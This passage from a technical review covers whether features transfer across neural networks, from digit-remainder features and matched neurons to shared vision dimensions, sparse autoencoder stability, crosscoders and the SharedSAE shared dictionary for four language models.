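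Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, determined the result. When numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into chunks of three digits. Each chunk of the answer was then a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry, so the model had to learn addition that wraps around at 1,000. Models trained with either optimizer showed clear spikes and allowed almost perfect readout of remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10.

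When every number and sum fitted into one token, no sum had to wrap round. The representations varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes did little better than guessing. With AdamW, the model learned to solve new sums with one seed but not the other. In a further test on six-digit addition, the model learned the usual features when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks, but not when the tokenizer kept most numbers whole.

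The periods depend on how people write numbers, too. In models trained on addition in base 15, probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the same theorem that inspired McCracken and colleagues. Arithmetic modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and arithmetic modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but 16 is a power of 2, so arithmetic modulo 16 doesn't split this way. The explanation fits all three bases, but that is a small number of cases.

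Much of what these models share therefore comes from conventions rather than from properties of numbers themselves. Two language models can learn the same feature because both were trained on numbers written in base 10 and both use tokenizers that split numbers in similar ways. The finding would still transfer between most current models, but it might not transfer to a model trained on the same text with a new tokenizer.

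### From small models to large ones

Fu and colleagues also tested eight existing models, including transformers and recurrent networks, with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Readout for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 was nearly perfect in all of them (κ was at least 98). So the feature they had studied in small models appears in much larger ones too.

The larger models also had features that the small ones lacked. On GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the probe did no better than guessing for remainders modulo 3 or modulo 7. On DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), κ was 99 for modulo 3 and 84 for modulo 7. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba reached 99 for modulo 3 and the slightly larger Llama 3.2 3B only 74. The models also differ in training data, so this comparison can't establish which difference matters. The results do suggest that finding a feature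 in a small model is better evidence about a large one than failing to find it.

The causal evidence comes from models with 300 million parameters, because nobody has retrained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on text with scrambled numbers. We have to assume that the same information in the text is responsible in larger models. Numbers are also unusually easy to study, since every number has a known last digit and researchers can replace numbers without changing the words around them. It is much less clear what they would have to remove to study an abstract concept.

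## Comparing neurons and visual dimensions across trained networks and brains

Researchers can also compare two trained models by running both on the same inputs. This measures how much the models share, and it works on models in practical use.

### Matching neurons by their activity

The simplest method looks for pairs of neurons that are active on the same inputs. Suppose we show two image networks the same few thousand photographs, and let aₖ and bₖ be the outputs of one neuron from each network on photograph k. Their correlation is

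r = Σ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √[Σ (aₖ − ā)² × Σ (bₖ − b̄)²],

where ā and b̄ are the two neurons' average outputs. If the outputs rise and fall in exact proportion, r is 1. If there is no linear relationship between them, r is 0. Computing r for every possible pair gives each neuron a best partner, so this is a test of Sense 4 (matching neurons or latents).

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues applied the method to copies of one image classifier that differed only in random seed. Some neurons had a close match in other copies, and others had none. Some small groups of neurons matched only as groups, covering the same low-dimensional space in each copy but along different axes.

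Dravid and colleagues (2023) looked for matching neurons across networks with different designs and training, including classifiers and image generators, and called them *Rosetta neurons*. As Yao and Feucht explain, two neurons match only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours by correlation. When Dravid and colleagues enlarged the matched neurons' pattern of activity in a generator, its picture looked zoomed in, and when they shifted the pattern, the picture shifted too. The matched neurons therefore helped to produce the image and didn't merely correlate with its content.

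In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) measured how common matching neurons are, using 100 million tokens of text and GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. Among thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well with almost anything, so they subtracted a baseline: the best correlation a neuron achieved after they randomly rotated the other model's layer. A rotation keeps all the layer's information but scrambles which neuron does what. Only 1% to 5% of neurons, depending on the model, beat the baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

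Most of these universal neurons had a recognisable function. Some responded to a particular word or letter, to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to a topic. Others acted on the model's output, for example by making its predictions more or less confident, switching off an attention head, or promoting or suppressing a whole class of next words.

A share of 1% to 5% is low for models with the same data and architecture, and it is evidence against the fourth step of the data-constraint argument at the level of neurons. The models may still have learned the same features. Longon and colleagues' two neurons correlated at only 0.58 even though their networks had identical features, and they would fall below Gurnee and colleagues' cutoff if the baseline were above 0.08.

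### Which concepts get their own neurons

Two models could also have dedicated neurons for the same concepts without the neurons themselves matching. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) tested this on two language models for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, using 58 constructs from Python and 57 from Rust.

For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote a set of prompts that used it and varied everything else. A second set contained the keyword "for" only in comments, strings or variable names. Wilam then found the units (entries in the output of each layer's MLP) that were active on every prompt in the first set. The *concept fraction* is the share of these units that were not also active on every prompt in the second set. If 200 units are active on every loop prompt and 150 of them are also active on every keyword-only prompt, the concept fraction is 50/200,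 or 0.25.

The answer depended on what Wilam compared:

- **Task.** The two models ranked the constructs similarly by concept fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.
- **Language.** Rust constructs had a higher average concept fraction than Python ones, by a factor of 2.9 in Qwen and 2.1 in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes its constructs more distinctive.
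- **Model.** The concept fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both languages. DeepSeek also shared nearly twice as many units between the languages.

The similar rankings fit the data-constraint argument, since both models learned from code with the same grammar. The difference in depth is harder to interpret. Wilam counted a unit as active if its output was above 0.5 or below -0.5, and nearly every unit in Qwen's late layers was active by this measure, so some of the difference may reflect the scale of each model's activity. Wilam also compared only two models, which differ in data, design and seed, and so could not identify the cause. Even so, a researcher who finds loops at layer 18 of one model shouldn't assume they will be at layer 18 in another.

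### Whether neurons are the right unit

Matching neurons across two networks will understate what the networks share if neurons mix unrelated features. The standard example of mixing is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described in *Zoom In*. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 and believes the field misread its main examples.

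*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the new account of this neuron, in which it detects V shapes and round shapes suppress it. The V shapes include a fox's pointed face and the spray from a fireboat, as well as the front of a car. Earlier researchers had generated an image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the image, and the neuron looked like an animal detector.

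#### Changing only the architecture

In the experiment most relevant to transfer, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with the same training data and model size, but with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. The original researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. In the retrained version, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

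Better tools for examining neurons can't be the whole explanation, because Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and its deep layers were still messy. Training on the same photographs produced interpretable neurons in one architecture but not in the other. Data alone therefore doesn't determine whether features line up with neurons, which is a problem for the third and fourth steps of the argument when they are applied to neurons. The data could still determine which features the two networks contain. Testing this would require fitting a linear map between the networks, or comparing them in some other way that doesn't depend on features lining up with neurons.

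Neurons that people can interpret may also not be shared between networks. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In a more extreme test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were interpretable, but one of them replaced ten separate curve detectors. A person could understand both layers, yet most neurons in the full layer would have no one-to-one match in the reduced one.

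#### Language models

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of *neuron poles* (a neuron's positive or negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how much weak activity the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth *recursive generalization*. If neurons do grow by branching, two training runs could produce different branches from the same starting point, and both neurons would make sense to a person who knew their histories.

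The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of those blocks' neuron activations raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

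inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining what a large model does with one token could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a clear description.

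Other evidence supports neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE latents do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer, though the inputs have little in common. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

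By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, *principal components* (the directions along which a layer's activity varies most) explain the network more completely and more understandably than neurons do. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this may be another effect of early architectures. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture.

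Both sides could be right about different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where the need for space is greatest, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Yamins and Nayebi's theory makes a similar distinction between the two.

None of these studies repeats Gurnee and colleagues' comparison. If neurons in modern models are natural units, far more than 5% of them should recur when developers retrain a model from another seed. If most neurons were legible but few recurred, we could understand each model neuron by neuron but would have to start again with each new model.

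### Dimensions that many vision models share

Researchers can avoid the dispute by comparing dimensions computed from many neurons at once. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) split each network's activity on varied photographs into principal components. They then tested how well a linear regression on another network's activity predicted each component for photographs left out of the fitting. A component's *universality* is its average prediction score across all the other networks in its set. A score near 1 means the component can be recovered from any of them.

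They did this for over 200,000 dimensions, using 20 networks that differed only in seed, 19 with different architectures and 9 with different training tasks. Most dimensions scored near 0 and a small minority scored close to 1, even in the deepest layers they examined. The pattern was similar in all three sets of networks. This tally counts each principal component once, however little of the network's activity it accounts for. A network could therefore have mostly idiosyncratic dimensions and still share much of its overall activity with other networks.

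Untrained networks also had some universal dimensions. Natural photographs produce certain regular patterns even when they pass through random filters, so a shared dimension is not necessarily learned.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what the shared dimensions are about. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories, and computed how similar each model's second-to-last layer makes every pair of photographs. They then approximated each table of similarities S with 50 dimensions:

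Sᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ WᵢₖWⱼₖ, with every W ≥ 0.

Wᵢₖ is the strength of dimension k in photograph i. A dimension that is high for food, for example, adds to the similarity of any two pictures of food. Because no entry is negative, dimensions can only add similarity, which tends to make them easier to interpret.

Next, they paired the dimensions of every two models, one to one, and measured how closely each pair agreed about the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected so that chance agreement scores 0. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the decomposition on a single model gave a median agreement of 0.84, which is the highest score the method could be expected to give. The most universal dimensions reached about 64% of that.

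#### What the shared dimensions are about

People recruited online looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the photographs had in common. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by meaning, such as animals or food. Dimensions based only on appearance, such as colour or texture, were about equally common at every level of universality.

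This is encouraging for interpretability, because the dimensions most likely to transfer are also the ones people can name. But the model-specific dimensions mattered just as much to a model's overall similarities, so a catalogue of only the shared dimensions would omit much of what distinguishes one model from another. The photographs may also favour meaningful dimensions, because each shows an object from a category that people have a word for. The ranking of models by universality was similar on photographs of objects in cluttered scenes (a rank correlation of 0.81), but those objects were also familiar.

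#### What makes a model's dimensions universal

Mahner and colleagues then averaged the universality of each model's 50 dimensions and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | Number of models | Effect on average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | Not significant |
| Training task, from removing noise to classifying objects | 23 | Large: the type of task explained about 60% of the variation |
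| Method of learning from unlabelled images | 10 | One group of methods scored higher, but not significantly |
| Learning from images alone, from matching images to captions, or from both | 9 | Not significant |
| ImageNet with about 1,000 or 21,000 categories | 12 | Not significant |
| Choice of web-scale dataset | 7 | Scores were closer together than in most random sets of seven models |

Neither parameter count nor ImageNet accuracy predicted universality. Mahner and colleagues conclude that universality is a general property of learned visual representations and that no single design choice accounts for it.

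That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary, broadly trained vision models, but the evidence that design choices don't matter is weaker than it may look. Several comparisons involved only about ten models and could have missed sizeable effects. In the comparison of image and caption training, for example, the objective explained an estimated 38% of the variation, but this was not statistically significant. Comparing averages also can't detect whether two architectures have different sets of shared dimensions if both sets are about equally universal.

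Training data did seem to matter when it was narrow. In a separate comparison of four models that differed only in their training data, the one trained on faces alone had an average universality of 0.056, versus 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects. The data-constraint argument predicts this pattern, because broad samples of the same visual world, such as the seven web-scale datasets, should impose similar constraints and a sample of faces should not. The large effect of the training task also fits Cao and Yamins's view that the task limits which representations work.

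### Comparisons with brains

Comparing networks with brains is a further test, because brains differ from image networks in both architecture and training data. If the dimensions that networks share reflect the visual world, they should also appear in the brains of sighted animals.

Chen and Bonner tested how well brain scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs predicted each network dimension. The universal dimensions were by far the most predictable. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain. The dimensions shared by untrained networks were much less brain-like, so the similarity must come largely from learning.

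Mahner and colleagues found the same relationship in recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Across the 162 models, the average universality of a model's dimensions correlated at 0.74 with how well the model predicted the recordings, and at 0.76 with how well it predicted which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the less universal half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

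However, some of this agreement could come from people's needs and habits as well as from the world itself. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models mostly suit tasks that people find useful. They also examined nine models further trained to match human judgements of similarity, and universality had increased in eight of them. Training models toward human judgements can evidently make them more alike without any change in the visual world.

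Predicting responses to ordinary photographs doesn't show what each system ignores, either. Feather and colleagues (2023) tested this with *model metamers*, artificial images or sounds that produce nearly the same activity at some stage of a model as a natural one does. If a model ignored the same details as people, its metamers should look or sound natural to us. People often couldn't recognise metamers from late stages at all, and other models also tended not to recognise the metamers that people couldn't. Each model therefore ignored some differences that other models did not. Natural data may constrain what networks represent in natural images much more tightly than how they respond to other inputs. Ilyas and colleagues' adversarial images also depend on this difference.

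Harder tests of brain similarity have also revealed differences between models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but performed differently when researchers used them to create images meant to precisely control the firing of monkeys' neurons.

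The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis (2026) likewise points to constraints other than a common world. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bat and a moth in the same garden perceive very different things because they have different senses and needs. If the same is true of networks, a feature is most likely to transfer between models that receive similar inputs and use them for similar purposes. The training data for the face-only model came from the same world as the other models' data but covered only a small part of it.

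## Comparing the features that sparse autoencoders extract from different models

Few neurons recur even between models that differ only in their random seed, perhaps because each network mixes the same features into its neurons differently. Researchers train SAEs to undo this mixing, so many have compared SAE latents instead of neurons since 2023. Latents also let researchers compare different architectures. Mamba, a recurrent language model, has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons, but researchers can train an SAE on the hidden states of either.

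### How researchers pair latents

Each latent has an *encoder vector*, which determines how active the latent is on a given hidden state, and a *decoder vector*, which is the direction the latent adds when the SAE rebuilds the hidden state. If both SAEs were trained on the same model, a researcher can pair latents whose vectors point in similar directions. This doesn't work between different models, because their axes are unrelated and the number of dimensions often differs. Researchers instead run both models on the same text and correlate the latents' activity token by token, as they do with neurons.

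The similarity score depends on how latents are paired. If each latent in model A is paired with its best match in model B, several latents can share the same match, and scores tend to rise with the number of candidates in B. One-to-one pairing avoids this but leaves some latents with poor matches. Correlating activity also requires tokens that correspond between the models, so early studies used models with the same tokenizer.

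### Early comparisons between models

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2023) reported one of the first tests. It compared SAE latents from two one-layer language models and found latents in both that were active on the same concepts.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether matched latents are also arranged in the same way. They paired latents with similar activity, then compared the two sets of decoder vectors using SVCCA, which drops the weakest directions and measures how well linear maps can align the rest. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. In two small Pythia models, latents for calendar words scored 0.65, compared with 0.07 for random pairs.

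These scores cover only the latents left after filtering. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that were most active on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of pairs. A second score, which compares the distances between latents, was only 0.195 for the two Gemma models, though random pairing gave almost zero. The remaining latents therefore match much better after a linear map (Sense 3) than in their distances from one another (Sense 2).

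Lan and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights. These SAEs had very little in common with those from the trained model, so the similarity between trained models is unlikely to come from the text alone.

The most informative early comparison is by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*. They ran Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they recorded its highest correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer. They then repeated the procedure with less and less difference between the two sides:

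| What Pythia's latents were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Latents from Mamba | 0.681 |
| Latents from a Pythia trained with another seed | 0.725 |
| Latents from a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Random latents, equally sparse | almost always below 0.196 |

The model is the same in the third row, so a perfectly repeatable tool would score 1 there. The actual score is 0.19 lower. Changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only 0.04 more. Drops in correlation can't strictly be added up like this, but most of the shortfall seems to come from the SAEs rather than the models.

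The architecture may matter slightly more than this suggests. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia latent had twice as many candidate matches. Both models were also trained on the same dataset with the same tokenizer, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when the data differs.

Matching latents tended to appear at the same relative depth. A latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. This gives some support for using relative depth in comparisons of this kind, a choice Trott had left open.

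Neurons matched much less closely across the two models than SAE latents did. The correlation between a Pythia neuron and its best match in Mamba averaged 0.291. Fewer than 15% of neurons exceeded 0.4, while more than 55% of the SAE latents exceeded 0.7.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, examined the SAEs' own contribution directly. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's seed. They matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

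SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

This is a problem for the fifth step of the data-constraint argument, which says that interpretability tools recover features the network really has. It doesn't count against the first four steps, because only one network was involved, so the result can't show that features differ between networks. But it makes comparisons between networks much harder to interpret. If a researcher finds that 30% of latents match between two models, the models might be very different or identical.

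Some unmatched latents had clear meanings, though on average they were harder to describe than shared ones. One SAE trained on Pythia-160M had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in the second SAE was active on fragments of longer words, often in other languages. The model evidently represents something about those citations, even though the second SAE had no similar latent. Failing to find a latent in another model's SAE is therefore weak evidence that the other model lacks the feature.

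#### What makes latents repeatable

The instability depends partly on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in SAEs with more latents, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs with an older design, which penalises total activity (an L1 penalty) instead of fixing the number of active latents, were more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with small L1 SAEs reported that over 90% of latents recurred.

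*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction quality stabilized much earlier, so an SAE that reconstructs hidden states well may still have latents that another training run would not reproduce.

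Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a single latent could identify a concept chosen in advance, and SAEs did about equally well at every data budget. Unstable dictionaries are therefore good enough for locating one known concept in two models, but not for compiling the complete catalogue of features that Olah and colleagues hoped for.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes the instability less worrying. Latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction, and they cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. The SAEs find the same subspace but divide it up differently, as two dictionaries might with the circle of months. If most unmatched latents are like this, two models could share much more than a count of matching latents suggests.

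#### Common features and rare ones

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that SAEs are more consistent than their reputation suggests (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*). In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms. An SAE too small to hold all the atoms learns the most common ones, and a larger SAE learns those and some rarer ones.

They explain why with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a very small vocabulary, that person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a lone tree would then require a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so it soon becomes more efficient to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

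The theory predicts that many latents in small SAEs should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,000 latents. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents recurred between any two collections. Most of the directions found by principal component analysis didn't recur.

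These figures are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. A small SAE mostly contains common features, and each has many possible matches in a larger one, whereas two large SAEs can differ in thousands of rare latents. Peng and colleagues made all their comparisons within one model. If the theory is right, however, comparisons between models should work best for features that are common in both models' text. We would expect the same if data constrains common concepts more tightly than rare ones.

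### Crosscoders and their two biases

One response to unstable dictionaries is to train a single dictionary on both models. A *crosscoder* reads the two models' hidden states for the same text and gives each latent one activity, fᵢ. Each latent also has two decoder vectors, one for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds the hidden states as

model A: Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴬ  model B: Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴮ.

A latent for "August", for example, would add one direction to model A's reconstruction and another direction to model B's. To see which model uses a latent, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

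R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖).

A value of R near 0.5 means that both models use the latent, and a value near 1 or 0 means that only one does. Latents no longer need to be matched after training, but whether a latent counts as shared now depends on the training objective, which can push R in either direction.

#### Too many shared latents

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain that the usual objective favours shared latents because it rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing both models' activations. Many crosscoders have a fixed number of places for active latents, and a shared latent takes up one place but reduces the error for two models, while an exclusive latent reduces it for only one. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) describe the same competition among latents for these places when one model is a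 lightly retrained copy of the other.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that, in tests on artificial data, crosscoders learned concepts exclusive to one model later than concepts shared by both. They also trained a standard crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

#### Too many exclusive latents

An L1 penalty can have the opposite effect. In a crosscoder, it charges each latent

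f × (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖).

The penalty is exactly the same for one "August" latent that serves both models as for two "August" latents that serve one model each. It therefore doesn't push the crosscoder to merge the two, and a researcher would count them as two features, each exclusive to one model. The penalty also shortens decoder vectors. If a feature is weak in model B, its vector for B may shrink to zero, so that the feature looks exclusive to model A. Kassem and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues (2025) had identified both problems and called them latent decoupling and shrinkage.

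Limiting the number of active latents discourages splitting, because two latents take up two places. It therefore helps with the second bias but not the first, so the share of a crosscoder's latents classified as common to two models is not a reliable measure of how much the models have in common.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two small language models trained on the same billion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model, and the other was dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. Of the final crosscoder's latents, 18,940 (about 82%) were shared, 3,226 were used mainly by the dense model, and 910 were used mainly by the mixture-of-experts model.

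Chaudhari and colleagues thought that their first, standard crosscoder had overestimated how much the two models share, because the models' decoder vectors for many "shared" latents were at right angles to each other. That evidence is weak, because the two models' axes are unrelated. To correct the supposed overestimate, they forced some shared latents to have identical decoder vectors in both models, which imposes a common direction that the models may not have. The 82% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

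### Features found in only one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken changed the crosscoder's structure to find differences between models, reserving some latents for model A and some for model B. Each model's reconstruction could use only its own latents and the shared ones. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts.

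They then used it to compare models from different families. The exclusive latents included:

- **Chinese Communist Party alignment** in Qwen3-8B, and also in a version of Qwen3 that DeepSeek had trained further. Strengthening or weakening the latent changed how far the model censored sensitive topics and repeated the party's positions.
- **American exceptionalism** in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the latent made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect.
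- **Refusal to reproduce copyrighted text** in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Changing the latent switched the refusal on or off.

To check that such latents were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate linear map from that model to the other and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered both models and asked an AI judge how similar the effects were. Latents from the reserved sections received the maximum exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

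We can't tell from these results how many features are exclusive, because the researchers choose the size of the reserved sections in advance (5% in the main comparison). Llama may also still represent the Communist Party's positions. The exclusive part seems to be a single direction that controls whether the model adopts them.

The examples probably reflect developers' choices about how models should behave more than the structure of natural text. The data-constraint argument gives no reason to expect different models to share such features. They are also among the features that safety researchers most want to find, and an open model may be a poor substitute for a closed one when looking for them.

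### One dictionary for four language models

The most ambitious attempt at a shared dictionary is by Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. In September 2026 they reported training one dictionary of 32,768 latents on four language models with between one and two billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models come from different developers and have different tokenizers. Training works as follows:

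1. The method divides each text into short stretches that begin and end at the same place in all four tokenizations. In 93% of cases a stretch is a single token.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which scores every latent in the shared dictionary.
3. The method rescales the four lists of scores so that no model dominates, adds them, and selects the top 128 latents for all four models. Half the time, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone.
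4. Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's hidden state from the selected latents. It must also rebuild the hidden state from each other model's scores for those latents, after an adjustment for scale.

The random selection in the third step lets a researcher later use the dictionary with one model at a time. Ognev and colleagues found this difficult with two earlier methods. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) developed the first, *Universal SAEs*, for vision models. A randomly chosen model encodes each batch of data, and all the models decode it. When Ognev and colleagues rebuilt this method for language models, it explained 76.0% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 80.3% for SharedSAE. The second, SPARC, selects latents by adding the models' scores without balancing them. It explained 61.3% when each model was used alone.

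Separate SAEs for each model explained 83.1%, so SharedSAE kept 96.6% of their performance. Its latents were also much more consistent across models than those of separate SAEs. When latents were selected separately for each model, the median correlation between a latent's activity in two models was 0.785. When Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs and matched the latents afterwards, it was 0.428, even though each latent was paired with its best match. Two separate SAEs on the same Qwen3 model reached 0.770, slightly below SharedSAE's 0.785 across four models.

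#### Labels and effects

A shared dictionary is most useful if a researcher can describe a latent once and apply the description to every model. For each of 90 latents, Ognev and colleagues wrote one description per model, based on the text that most activated the latent in that model, before comparing the descriptions. For 88 latents, all four descriptions named the same concept. They had selected most of these latents partly because their activity correlated well across models, so the rate of agreement is probably lower for a randomly chosen latent.

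In a broader test of 100 sampled latents, from common to rare, most had no clear description. Only 10.6% of latent-model pairs had a description that reached a clarity of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%. Descriptions that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four, so a clear description usually carries over to the other models.

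The latents' effects are less similar across models. When Ognev and colleagues added a latent's direction to each model's hidden states, the 30 words it promoted most overlapped by a median of only 19% between models. Mismatched latents had zero overlap, and differences in language and spelling hide some of the similarity between matched ones. Latents for broad topics such as geology could steer all four models, but latents that detect month names never steered any of them towards months.

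#### Attaching new models

Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached models that had not been used to build it. They had to train only the new model's encoder, decoder and related offsets. When they held out one of the original four models and attached it this way, training took under an hour on one graphics processor. The existing latents and their descriptions stayed the same.

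In these tests, the researchers trained a dictionary on three of the models and then attached the fourth. On average, the fourth reached 97.9% of the performance of its own separate SAE, and its latents correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its ordinary attention with a recurrent mechanism, reached 97.2%. Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer, and a version of Llama 3.2 trained to follow instructions both performed slightly better than with their own SAEs.

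### How far the training forces the sharing

Some of this agreement comes from the method. The training procedure makes the models use the same latents and rewards each model's scores for reconstructing the others, which partly explains the high correlations between latents. Letting each model select latents independently doesn't fully remove this effect, because the encoders have already been trained to agree.

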